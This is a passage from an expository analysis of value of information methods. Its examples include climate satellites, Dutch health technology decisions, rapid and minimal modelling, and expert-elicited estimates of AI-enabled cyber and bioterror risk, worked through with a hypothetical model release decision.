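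When we learn something can matter much more under a stricter policy. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* compares knowing climate sensitivity from the start with learning about it gradually. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. With a limit of 2 °C, full knowledge from the start would save $5.87 trillion a year, and gradual learning would save $3.31 trillion, or 44% less. With a looser limit of 2.5 °C, full knowledge is less than a quarter as valuable. Early knowledge is probably worth more under the stricter limit because there is less room to correct a mistake about emissions.

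Analysts have also valued research on possible new policies. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight, and people disagree about whether even research on it is wise. In *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, Harding, Belaia and Keith (2024) estimated that a one-third reduction in uncertainty about how well it works, achieved by 2030, would be worth around $4.5 trillion. Most of this value comes from less climate damage, so the estimate assumes that the world would use the results to decide whether and how much to geoengineer.

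### A satellite that would detect warming sooner

The assumptions behind such figures are easiest to see in studies of CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission to measure the climate more accurately than existing instruments. Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues (2014), in *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems*, assumed that society would continue business as usual until it was confident enough that warming had passed a critical rate, and would then switch to lower emissions. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, kept the same condition for switching but let society choose among four emissions paths at that point. They also subtracted the cost of cutting emissions, which the earlier calculation had left out.

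The trigger is 95% confidence that the world is warming by at least 0.2 °C per decade. Natural variation and errors in the instruments both obscure the trend. If V is their combined effect and t is the number of years of observation, the standard error of the yearly trend is

σ = √(12V / t³)

and the trigger is reached when the measured warming per decade is greater than 0.2 + 1.65 × 10σ. Because of the cube, uncertainty falls quickly as the record grows. A better instrument reduces V but can't remove natural variation. Halving V would shorten the wait by about a fifth, for example from 30 years to 24.

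Cooke and colleagues value the satellite by drawing a possible climate sensitivity and calculating when each observing system would reach the trigger. Society picks the emissions path with the highest expected net benefit at each of those dates. The satellite's value is how much more acting at the earlier date is worth than acting at the later one, averaged over the possible sensitivities. The table shows this value at three discount rates, next to the present value of $1 trillion of damage avoided in 100 years.

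| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years | Estimated value of the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85 billion | $16.70 trillion |
| 3% | $52 billion | $9.00 trillion |
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $1.07 trillion |

Doubling the discount rate from 2.5% to 5% cuts the value by about 94%, because most of the damage from emissions comes many decades later. Discounting had little effect on the EVPI of a five-year treatment decision. The estimate also assumes that by 2020 a new observation or method would have greatly reduced uncertainty about how particles in the air affect warming. Without that, scientists could infer much less about climate sensitivity from a precise temperature record, and learning would take longer with either system.

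A bigger problem is the assumption that society does nothing until the trigger, which may not be its best choice without the satellite. One of the model's four paths is designed to best balance costs and damages if climate sensitivity is 3 °C, near the middle of the usual estimates. If society already has good reason to follow that path, part of the satellite's estimated value comes from ending an unreasonable delay, which society could do without the satellite.

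This can matter a lot in the release decision. If the developer's policy were to release every model openly unless somebody proved it dangerous, rather than to restrict the model, its expected payoff without information would be 20 instead of 60. Perfect information raises the payoff to 92, so it would appear to be worth 72, but 40 of that comes from dropping a bad policy and only 32 from learning anything.

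The estimate assumes that governments will hold back while the evidence is at 94% and promptly choose the best policy when it reaches 95%. Cooke and colleagues could defend the first assumption, because many governments do wait for proof, and the satellite would then bring action forward. But if a government does hold back at 94%, it is harder to believe that it would promptly choose the best policy at 95%.

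### Targets that make information look harmful

Other assumptions about policy can make the value of information negative. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered*, which updates PRICE, deals with this problem in models where governments commit to a temperature target and try to meet it as cheaply as possible.

Suppose that climate sensitivity is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and that meeting a target would cost 0%, 2% or 10% of income respectively. The government requires at least a two-thirds chance of meeting the target. Without information, it spends 2% and accepts that it will miss the target if sensitivity is high. If it learns the sensitivity first, it has to meet the target in every case, at an average cost of 4%. Learning appears to make the government worse off by 2% of income.

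This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that people choose the action with the highest expected utility. Under a fixed target with a required probability, avoiding the damage in the high case counts for nothing, and the government can't decide that 10% is too much to pay. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (2023) uses a method that puts a cost on the risk of missing the target, so the government can trade that risk against the cost of cutting emissions. Any regulator that aims for a fixed level of risk, including the target-risk regulator in EPA's case study, could have a similar problem.

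### What if governments do not act?

All the climate figures assume that governments would change their emissions in response to what they learn. Hope acknowledged that the $10 trillion depended on governments taking appropriate action, but said better information may still be valuable when people and governments do not act optimally.

One way to allow for inaction is to multiply the value by the chance that governments respond. At a discount rate of 3%, even a 1% chance would leave the satellite worth $90 billion. Cooke and colleagues describe their estimate as a very large multiple of the mission's cost, so building it could be justified even with considerable doubt about whether governments would respond. However, the satellite only provides the information a few years earlier than existing instruments would. If governments will act only after an election, a treaty or a disaster, and the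 existing instruments will have detected the trend by then, the earlier warning is worth nothing to emissions policy.

Freeman, Groom and Zeckhauser (2015) offer a different reply in *Better Predictions, Better Allocations*. Governments, firms and households have to prepare for a warmer climate even if the world never agrees to cut emissions. In their model, a person faces either severe or moderate damage and receives a signal about which is more likely. The person can then change how much they save, and can pay for protection such as flood defences or a move to a safer place. In the model, better signals make a risk-averse person better off, and are worth more when protection is available as well as saving.

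This reply is convincing for forecasts that people can use locally. Freeman and colleagues point out that adaptation mostly needs local information, which is much less certain than global averages. For instance, three climate models predicted about the same average warming for China but disagreed about whether it would get more rain or less. Someone deciding where to build a flood wall would learn little from a more precise estimate of global climate sensitivity. Climate research can therefore have value without a treaty, but this reply doesn't justify the trillion-dollar figures, because they come from changes in emissions.

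Estimates of this kind may be more useful for choosing between instruments than for deciding how much to spend on science as a whole. In *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, Golub, Wielicki and Mlynczak compared a system that would improve temperature measurements with one that would measure how clouds affect warming. They concluded that the second would be worth more if it greatly reduced uncertainty about clouds. Doubts about the discount rate and about governments apply to both systems, so they affect the comparison less than the estimated value of either system, unless one would deliver its answer much earlier.

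### Learning, choosing and acting

In the chemical and climate cases, much of the value of information comes from acting earlier. In the crane study, it comes from choosing a different strategy, which makes the study a purer case of what EVPI measures. The study left out timing almost entirely, and Runge and colleagues admitted that this could matter because meadows may take years to restore. Its near-zero results for pairs and survival are probably its most useful findings, because they identify monitoring that the refuge could do without.

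The cases also have different weak points. The refuge manager took part in the workshop and could change the strategy every year, so there was a good chance he would use an answer, but years of work did not produce one. A satellite would almost certainly measure the warming trend more precisely eventually, but no single person or government controls the world's emissions. EPA can get a result from its fast test within a year and has the power to regulate, so the test's usefulness depends heavily on how often the result is wrong.

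An estimate of a study's value has to include all of these things. In the release decision, perfect information is worth 32. An investigation that has an even chance of settling whether the model is dangerous, and otherwise reveals nothing, is worth 16. If there is also an even chance that the company's managers will restrict the model whatever the result, the investigation is worth 8.

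## Why do decision-makers rarely use it?

Researchers have published many value of information analyses, but agencies and research funders have used few of them. In *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues (2011) looked for both published analyses and evidence of their use. They searched the medical database MEDLINE for papers in English from 1990 to June 2010, using terms such as "value of information" and "EVPI". They found 230 results and read 116 papers in full. Eighty applied the method to a health question, and 18 covered only theory.

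They then searched the websites of 12 organisations in seven countries that assess health technologies. Only NICE and the Dutch Health Care Insurance Board gave guidance on the method. They found 22 analyses, including nine they already had from MEDLINE. Of the other 13, eight came from the UK and five from Canada. The Dutch board's own reports contained no such analyses.

Murphy (2020), in *Exploring the VALUE of Information Analysis Empirical Landscape*, searched a different database, EBSCO, and judged 30 of 675 results relevant. The exclusions also differed, so the lower count doesn't mean that use had fallen. More than 80% of the 30 studies were from the previous ten years. Most accompanied an economic evaluation, so the analysts probably already had a model. Twenty-nine reported EVPI in money, but only 13 reported the value of learning particular inputs.

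Neither of these measures can show that a particular study is worth running, which requires the EVSI and the ENBS. The review *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (2026) found no studies that reported them. Health services often adopt advanced cell therapies under agreements to collect more data, so the choice of study design matters a lot. The review searched only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some analyses.

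Counting papers doesn't show whether anyone used the results. A Dutch policy on expensive hospital drugs is a more direct test of whether officials use value of information analysis. If a drug would add more than €2.5 million a year to spending, the health system could pay for it for four years while researchers collected data, then reassess it. *Use of Value of Information in Healthcare Decision Making* (Bindels, Ramaekers and colleagues, 2015) examined five cases published in 2013 and 2014. None included a value of information analysis, which could have helped officials decide whether to collect more data and which data to collect.

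### What the people involved say

Bindels and colleagues also held three two-hour focus groups with 25 people who worked on these decisions. They classed people as moderately experienced if they had carried out or used an analysis only a few times.

| Group | No experience | Moderate experience | Much experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Policy makers | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Company representatives | 2 | 5 | 0 |

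All three groups thought the method could help with decisions about research. They may have been more favourable than most officials, because the team recruited them through its own professional networks and began each session with a talk on the method.

Their explanations for its low use were mostly practical. Company representatives said that few people knew how to do the analysis and that policy makers had trouble interpreting it. Researchers complained about computing time and said that analyses often ignore doubts about the structure of the model, such as which treatments to compare and which events to include. Policy makers wanted to consider things outside the model, such as how doctors would prescribe the drug.

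People in all three groups said the best study design is sometimes impossible. For example, researchers can't run a randomized trial if every patient is already taking the drug. This is a weak objection to the method, because analysts can limit the comparison to feasible designs, as Bindels and colleagues recommend.

Company representatives had a more serious complaint, describing a case in which decision-makers received an analysis and then ignored it when deciding on further research. Researchers and company representatives agreed that doing the analysis was pointless unless officials would accept the results, including a finding that no more research was worthwhile. Some policy makers feared that nobody would do the analysis if it were optional.

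In *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues followed a real decision on whether Dutch breast screening should use digital mammography or tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of X-ray. They attended steering committee meetings and met regularly with the analysts, so they didn't have to rely only on what people remember and are willing to say, as focus groups do. They then checked their list of obstacles in a workshop that included patients, clinicians, regulators and industry. The obstacles included people's attitudes, gaps in skills, and organisations that weren't ready to use the method. Some arose before anyone calculated the value of information, when people were deciding what the assessment was for and building the economic model.

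Value of information analysis normally follows an economic assessment, but many health systems don't do one, so they have no model of costs and benefits to reuse when valuing research. In *Avoiding health technology assessment*, Teerawattananon, Painter and colleagues (2021) surveyed 193 people about the reasons they had heard for not assessing health technologies. They describe such assessment as underused, especially in low- and middle-income countries.

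New systems for choosing research can also leave the method out because few people know it. *Embedding stakeholder preferences in setting priorities for health research* describes the design of an Australian tool for ranking proposals. The designers considered using value of information or return on investment as a criterion. They left it out of their main survey exercise because few people knew the concepts, reliable estimates needed technical expertise, and including it might have counted a proposal's significance twice. They asked about it in separate questions instead.

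### Thresholds that officials will not state

Researchers and company representatives in the Dutch groups wanted an official limit on what the health service would pay for a QALY, which the Netherlands had never set. Analysts had used unofficial figures such as €20,000 for preventive care, and the Dutch study of navigated surgery used €80,000.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a drug costs €2,500 more per patient than the existing treatment and is expected to add 0.05 QALYs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The cost is certain and the uncertainty about QALYs is normally distributed, so the unit normal loss function gives the EVPI.

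| Threshold per QALY | Expected net benefit per patient | EVPI per patient | EVPI for 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | −€1,500 | €29 | €29,000 |
| €50,000 | €0 | €997 | €997,000 |
| €80,000 | €1,500 | €957 | €957,000 |

A €300,000 study couldn't be worthwhile at the lowest threshold but might be at either of the others. An official who won't choose between €20,000 and €50,000 therefore can't use the result. But the EVPI stays between about €950 and €1,000 for every threshold from €50,000 to €80,000, so an official who is sure the right threshold is in that range doesn't need to choose an exact figure. Bindels and colleagues likewise say that a fixed threshold is needed only if the value of research changes a lot across the plausible range.

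To avoid putting a price on health, some policy makers in the groups suggested that analysts set the smallest medical benefit that would justify using a treatment, then value research by whether it would show a benefit at least that large. Officials would still have to state a threshold, but a medical one may be easier to defend in public.

### Who pays, who decides and who benefits

In the release decision, one developer pays for the test and then decides what to do, but the Dutch drug decisions involved a public institute, companies, and the doctors who had to collect much of the data during ordinary care. Company representatives said that nobody had settled who should pay for additional research, and they wanted each funder to agree to a maximum budget in advance.

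Even a funder with a clear budget may count only some of the people who benefit. Meltzer and colleagues note that UK analyses typically use the UK population, then about 60 million, although the US had 300 million people and the world 7 billion. If the disease were equally common in both countries and the decision the same, a trial would look five times as valuable to a US funder as to a UK one. Each could reject a trial worth its cost to the two countries together. An AI developer that considers only its own release decision would similarly undervalue a test whose results could help other developers.

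Funders and researchers may also have reasons to favour research whether or not it would change a decision, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Reporting only EVPI makes research look attractive, because EVPI is at least as high as the value of any real study. Researchers who hope to run the next trial have little reason to calculate the value of their own design, which might be less than its cost.

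### What better software has fixed

Regression and the other shortcuts, now available in free software, have cut many EVSI calculations from months to minutes, so computing time is less of a reason to skip the analysis than it was.

Rothery, Glynn and Koffijberg argue in *Rapid Value of Information Using Minimal Modelling* that even with efficient computation, somebody still has to build the decision model. This is especially hard for research funders, which often have rigid timetables and can't build a full model for every proposal. The first pilot for the NHS research programme, which Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues describe in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, already aimed to establish what resources the method would need. Software also can't set a threshold, decide who pays, or ensure that a committee acts on a result it dislikes.

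When an agency has a model but doesn't calculate EVPI, doubt about whether anyone will use the answer is a better explanation than the effort of modelling, because the calculation takes almost no extra work once the model exists.

### When a full analysis is not worthwhile

Skipping the analysis can be sensible for a funder that would have to build the model first. Suppose an analysis costs £50,000 and has a 10% chance of showing that a proposed study would be worthless. If the funder would otherwise have paid for the study, the analysis saves an expected £30,000 on a £300,000 study and £300,000 on a £3 million trial, so it is worth doing only for the trial.

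The Dutch participants agreed that some decisions don't need the analysis. Officials can see without a calculation when a drug is so expensive or so cheap for what it does that no plausible finding would change the decision. Some participants also questioned whether the method added much to the sensitivity analyses they already had. It does add something, because a sensitivity analysis can show that a treatment has a 40% chance of being the wrong choice without showing whether the mistake would be serious.

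Another argument for low use is that the results look more precise than they are. Meltzer and colleagues multiply the value per patient by the share of patients whose doctors will follow the new evidence and by the chance that the evidence will still be relevant in later years. Analysts usually leave out both factors. If 60% of doctors follow the evidence and there is a 10% chance each year that a new treatment makes it irrelevant, the total value over five years falls by about half, even without discounting.

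Among the simpler analyses that Meltzer and colleagues reviewed, estimates of population EVPI ran from about $505,000 to $308 billion. The highest estimate, for one treatment question, was more than eight times the $37.1 billion that the ten largest public and philanthropic funders of health research spent in 2013, according to *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*. Any trial would cost far less than $308 billion, so the estimate hardly helps a funder decide whether to pay for one.

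These are good reasons to distrust a single large total, but they don't show that a committee would do better without calculations. Its members would still have to assume how many patients would benefit and for how long, and outsiders would find those assumptions harder to check. A range of results under different assumptions would help more than one exact figure, particularly for catastrophic AI risk, where analysts lack reliable estimates for many inputs.

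### Upper bounds and minimal modelling

An analyst can sometimes rule out a study without any modeling. Even if little is known about a treatment, its value can't exceed the total harm the disease causes, so research on it can't be worth more than that either. In the release decision, a developer that currently restricts the model could gain at most 40 from any study, which is the gain from opening a safe model. It can therefore reject a study that costs 41 without estimating the chance of danger. But a study may be worth far less than such a bound, so a high bound isn't a reason to fund it.

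Meltzer and colleagues recommend estimating the value itself by "minimal modelling", which means without a full model of the disease and its treatment, when there is a suitable clinical trial. This works best if the trial measured each patient's QALYs and costs until the treatments no longer made a difference, for example until everyone had recovered or died.

The analyst treats the trial's patients as representative of all patients and draws a new sample from each treatment group, allowing the same patient to appear more than once. The difference between the groups' average net benefits is one possible value for the new treatment's advantage. The analyst repeats this thousands of times. Suppose just five repetitions give advantages of £400, £900, −£300, £700 and −£200. The average is £300, so the health service would choose the new treatment. That choice would be wrong in two of the five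 samples, losing £300 and £200, so the estimated EVPI is £500 / 5 = £100 per patient.

Many trials end too soon or measure something other than quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so the analyst may need a small model to fill the gap. In a study of group therapy for postnatal depression, analysts converted scores from a depression questionnaire into quality-of-life weights and multiplied them by time to get QALYs. Other analysts have used simple survival curves to estimate how long patients would live after a trial ended.

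Meltzer and colleagues found 18 applications of these approaches, half of which used no modelling. Minimal modelling is best suited to short illnesses and end-of-life care, where a trial can observe the whole effect. It also gives no EVPPI, so it can indicate that more research may be worthwhile but not which input to study.

### Rapid analysis from trial results

An even quicker method uses only the published result for a treatment's main outcome. The analyst uses the estimated effect and its standard error to calculate the expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment, then multiplies that loss by the number of patients. If the funder wants to compare different diseases, the analyst then converts the outcome into QALYs.

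In the OPTIMISE trial of fluid treatment during gut surgery, for example, complications or deaths were 6.8 percentage points less common with the treatment. The figures for 734 patients imply a standard error of about 3.6 points, which gives a 3% chance that the treatment makes outcomes worse. The EVPI is 3.6 × L(6.8 / 3.6), or about 0.04 percentage points. For the 270,503 patients in the full analysis, perfect information would prevent about 110 complications or deaths.

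The EVPI in the full analysis was £65 million, or 3,250 QALYs at £20,000 each. The quick estimate would match this only if preventing one complication or death were worth about 29 QALYs, which is implausible for high-risk surgical patients. The estimates differ because the projected QALYs depended largely on deaths over the following months, which were much more uncertain than the main outcome. In the full analysis, the treatment had a 13% chance of being the worse choice. A funder using the quick estimate would have ranked the later trial much too low, unless it had used deaths as the outcome.

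The method is easier to trust when the main outcome is what the decision-maker cares about. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) applies a simplified analysis to 53 strategies for recruiting trial participants and 51 for retaining them. It uses existing meta-analyses to estimate how many participants per 1,000 are gained by adopting a strategy now, and how many are lost because nobody is sure whether it works.

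Suppose one strategy is expected to add 20 participants per 1,000 and another 2, each with a standard deviation of 30. Perfect information would add about 4.5 participants for the first and 11 for the second. Trial managers should adopt the first strategy now and give priority to research on the second. They can decide this without putting a price on a participant, but they would need one to compare the benefit of the research with its cost.

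Rapid analysis has played a part in at least one funding decision, when researchers included one in a successful application to the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research for a study of shoulder pain rehabilitation. This doesn't show that the application succeeded because of the analysis. Applicants also have a reason to leave out an analysis that gives a low value, so a funder would learn more by running the same calculation itself on every proposal.

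### Scoring on constructed scales

Some decision-makers have only a list of uncertainties and no trial to start from. In *A simplified method for value of information using constructed scales*, Runge, Rushing and colleagues (2023) separate EVPI into an uncertainty's size and its relevance to the decision. They propose a scale for scoring each part and demonstrate the method on research priorities for managing migratory birds as the climate changes. Both are ratio scales, so a score of 4 means twice as much as a score of 2, and zero means none.

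The earlier crane study allows a rough check of this kind of scoring against a full analysis. Suppose an analyst gives each possible cause of nest failure two scores, one point for every 10% of probability and one point for every 0.1 gained by switching to the best strategy for that cause, then rounds each score to a whole number and multiplies them.

| Cause of nest failure | Probability score | Gain score | Product | Contribution to EVPI in full analysis |
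|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies harass the parents | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.063 |
| People disturb the nests | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.038 |
| Biologists remove eggs too readily | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Unnatural rearing in captivity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Too little food at the refuge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores put the two most valuable causes in the right order and correctly give no value to learning about food. They are wrong for egg removal, because its probability of 4.4% rounds down to zero. An analyst should give a score of zero only to causes that are impossible or could not change the strategy.

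Multiplying the scores, rather than adding them, also matters. If the analyst added them, food would get 2 points, the same as egg removal and rearing, even though the manager would restore the meadows anyway. Many informal scoring systems add points, so people using them can end up recommending research that would not change any decision.

This is an easy test for the method because the scores come from the full analysis. Experts who scored each cause directly might make larger errors, especially about the gain, because they would have to imagine what the manager would do after each answer. The product also has no unit, so it can help a manager decide what to study first but not whether the study is worth its cost.

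## Where would the numbers for catastrophic AI risk come from?

The figures in the release example are invented. A real analysis of catastrophic AI risk would need an estimate for every input in this table.

| Input | What exists for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Developers know which releases and safeguards they could choose | Actions nobody has thought of |
| Probability of harm | Records of past cyberattacks | Comparable records for biological attacks or loss of control |
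| Meaning of a test result | A few controlled trials, and expert judgement | Data that connect test scores to real attacks |
| Effect of safeguards | Tests of single safeguards, and forecasts | Data on how much harm they prevent |
| Costs | Prices of tests and engineering | The value that legitimate users lose |
| Value of harm avoided | Standard prices for property and for small risks to life | An agreed value for a global catastrophe |

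Cyber risk has the best data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about attacks that have not happened. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research.

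Insurers might supply loss figures. The US government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For now, most of the missing numbers come from expert panels.

### From test scores to cyberattacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried using benchmark results to estimate the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack. They told experts which puzzle was the hardest an AI model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, then asked for the chance that criminals using the model would create malware. Professional forecasters estimated the chance without AI at 25%.

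The team invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. It excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood the questions. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One thought a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought isolated puzzles had little to do with the messy work of real malware. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles would not help, and recommended trials that directly measure how much AI helps people. In value of information terms, the model's score was already known, and the value lay in learning what it implied.

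Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack. Their models estimate yearly losses as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

and get the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and these nine assessed only one attack, ransomware against small firms. That alone required up to 50 estimates from each person, every one with a plausible range. For the other eight attacks, the team used an AI model that played five experts with different backgrounds.

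On the ransomware attack, where the team could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, a panel that is 70% lower on each of two factors gives a total about eleven times lower. The human panel did predict much larger increases in total losses than the simulated one, in places by more than a factor of ten. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also studies simulated panels, cites earlier work in which AI ratings of scenarios matched human ratings only moderately well.

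In two of the nine models, the estimated losses fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of late 2025. Responses from the simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their estimates also had narrower ranges than the starting data, which removed some very large losses and lowered the average. An analyst could mistake the effect of these narrower ranges for an effect of AI. The starting data were weak too, since attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they detect. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

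### From laboratory skills to epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. Its model starts with how many people have relevant training, then estimates how many could succeed, how many would try, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

Righetti models the effect of a future AI system that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of someone causing an epidemic with such a virus would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Annual deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model,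 and their median estimate was a rise from 2,000 deaths to 8,000.

The central figures for deaths seem to be medians, but calculating an expected payoff requires the mean. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution with Righetti's median and range, the mean is nearly 60,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. Unlikely but very deadly outcomes raise the mean, and these are also the hardest to estimate.

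Surveys show how widely people disagree. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several specified capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that participants were also asked how safeguards would change the risk.

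In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were known. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold gap. Of the 65 people who later learned that AI had not measurably helped novices finish the tasks, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

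Parry and colleagues also asked what people would believe after various results from a future trial, the information an EVSI calculation needs. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk and cost $3 billion a year, and an outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth using only if the risk is above 0.6%, so either result would justify it, with net gains of $0.5 billion and $3.5 billion a year. A trial with a 10% chance of the first result and a 2% chance of the second would be worth about $120 million for each year the safeguard is used. Those two chances are invented, and someone would have to estimate them as well.

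### Barrett's alternative to pricing lives

Righetti values 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. Anthony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) thought that such prices might be inappropriate for catastrophes on a global scale. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, therefore values research by how much it improves the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk:

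CEEVPI = E[ c_sᵇ × (p₀ᵃ − p_sᵃ) / (p₀ᵇ − p_sᵇ) − c_sᵃ ]

CEEVPI stands for cost-effectiveness-based expected value of perfect information. The best option, s, is the one that reduces the most risk per dollar, and c_s is its cost. The annual probability of a global catastrophe is p_s with that option in place and p₀ with no new measure. The letters b and a mean before and after research, and E is the average over simulated draws.

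Suppose the best option before research costs $100 million and lowers the annual risk by 10 in a million. Research then identifies an option that costs the same and lowers it by 15 in a million. At the first option's rate, a reduction of 15 in a million would have cost $150 million, so the research is worth up to $50 million. The formula omits the size of the loss because Barrett assumes that every global catastrophe is equally bad.

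Barrett illustrates the method with two options. Tracking and redirecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion and works only against visible objects. A year's food for everyone costs $1.8 trillion and could also help after a nuclear war or an impact by a dark comet.

| Risks included | Risk reduction per dollar, asteroid tracking | Risk reduction per dollar, food | Option more likely to be best | Value of perfect information |
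|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts and nuclear war | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Food (0.8) | $2 billion |
| Impacts only | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Tracking (0.999) | $400 million |

Including nuclear war reverses the choice and makes research five times as valuable. An analysis limited to one kind of catastrophe could therefore lead to both the wrong measure and the wrong research budget.

### Value without a change of choice

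Standard EVPI is zero if no answer would change the action, but Barrett acknowledges that the cost-effectiveness measure can be positive even if the best option stays the same.

This is hard to justify. Suppose the only option costs $100 million and is equally likely to lower the risk by 5 or by 15 in a million, so its expected reduction is 10 in a million. If research shows that the true figure is 15, the formula gives $50 million, and if it shows 5, the formula gives minus $50 million. The average is zero, as it should be, because the research can't change which option is chosen. But if the analyst draws the "before" figure at random too, the fraction in the formula is equally likely to be 1, 3, 1/3 or 1. Its average is 1.33, so the same research appears to be worth $33 million. The error arises because Barrett's derivation finds the value of research from ratios of averages, then rewrites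 the result as an average of ratios, which is generally different.

Another weakness of the illustration is that its result can depend on very few draws. Comparing the two options within each draw, using Barrett's distributions, gives totals close to the published ones, and all the value does come from changes of choice. But without nuclear war, food is the best option in only about ten of the 10,000 draws. For the average to be $400 million, those ten must be worth about $400 billion each, which is possible only because the food costs so much. Using the ratio of averages instead would put the value below minus $1 billion.

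The measure also can't show whether either option is worth buying, because it doesn't compare the risk reduction with other uses of the money. A funder with a fixed budget for reducing catastrophic risk may not need that comparison, but an AI developer deciding whether to restrict a model does.

### Changing the prior and the loss

Calculating standard EVPI requires a figure for the loss, but the answer does not always depend on that figure. This table varies the prior probability of danger and the payoff of openly releasing a dangerous model, which was −300 in the release example. The other payoffs stay the same.

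| Payoff of opening a dangerous model | Decision threshold | EVPI at 20% | EVPI at 1% | EVPI at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 40% | 12 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| −300 | 10% | 32 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| −3,000 | 1.3% | 32 | 30.6 | 0.3 |
| −30,000 | 0.13% | 32 | 39.6 | 3.0 |
| −300,000 | 0.013% | 32 | 39.6 | 30.0 |
| −3,000,000 | 0.0013% | 32 | 39.6 | 40.0 |

If the developer would release the model openly without more information, EVPI rises with the size of the loss. Once the loss is large enough that the developer would restrict the model, EVPI stops rising, because information can then only help by avoiding an unnecessary restriction. For a developer who puts the chance of danger at 20%, EVPI is therefore the same whether the loss is 300 or 3 million. If the developer puts the chance at 0.01%, EVPI changes by a factor of about 1,000 over the same range of losses.

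The value of a real test is more sensitive to the size of the loss than EVPI is. The stronger test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, has an EVSI of 14.4 with the original payoffs. If the loss is greater than 660, the test is worth nothing, because a clear result still leaves too much danger. EVPI is 32 in both cases. A developer facing a catastrophic loss could therefore find that no available test is worth anything, even though certainty would be valuable.

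Restricting the model has no risk in this example. Suppose instead that the developer can afford only one of two safeguards, which prevent different, equally likely kinds of failure, and that there is a 0.1% chance that one of these failures will occur. Knowing which kind to prevent would be worth 0.05% of the loss. That is 500 if the loss is a million, and 500,000 if it is a billion. If the loss is infinite, the information is infinitely valuable, and the developer should pay any price for it. But if some danger would remain even with perfect information, EVPI is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

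Barrett cites published values for preventing a global catastrophe, which range from $10 billion to infinity. An analyst can cap the loss to get a finite answer, but in a case like the two safeguards, the answer is then proportional to the cap.

### Dangers missing from the model

EVPI covers only the uncertainties included in the analysis. Suppose the release analysis leaves out a second, independent danger that would cause the same loss and has a probability of 5%. The analyst still reports that learning about the first danger is worth 32. But a model free of the first danger still has a 5% chance of the second, so opening it is worth 80 instead of 100, and the information is worth only 16. If the missing danger has a probability of 15%, the developer should restrict the model whatever it learns about the first danger, so the information is worth nothing.

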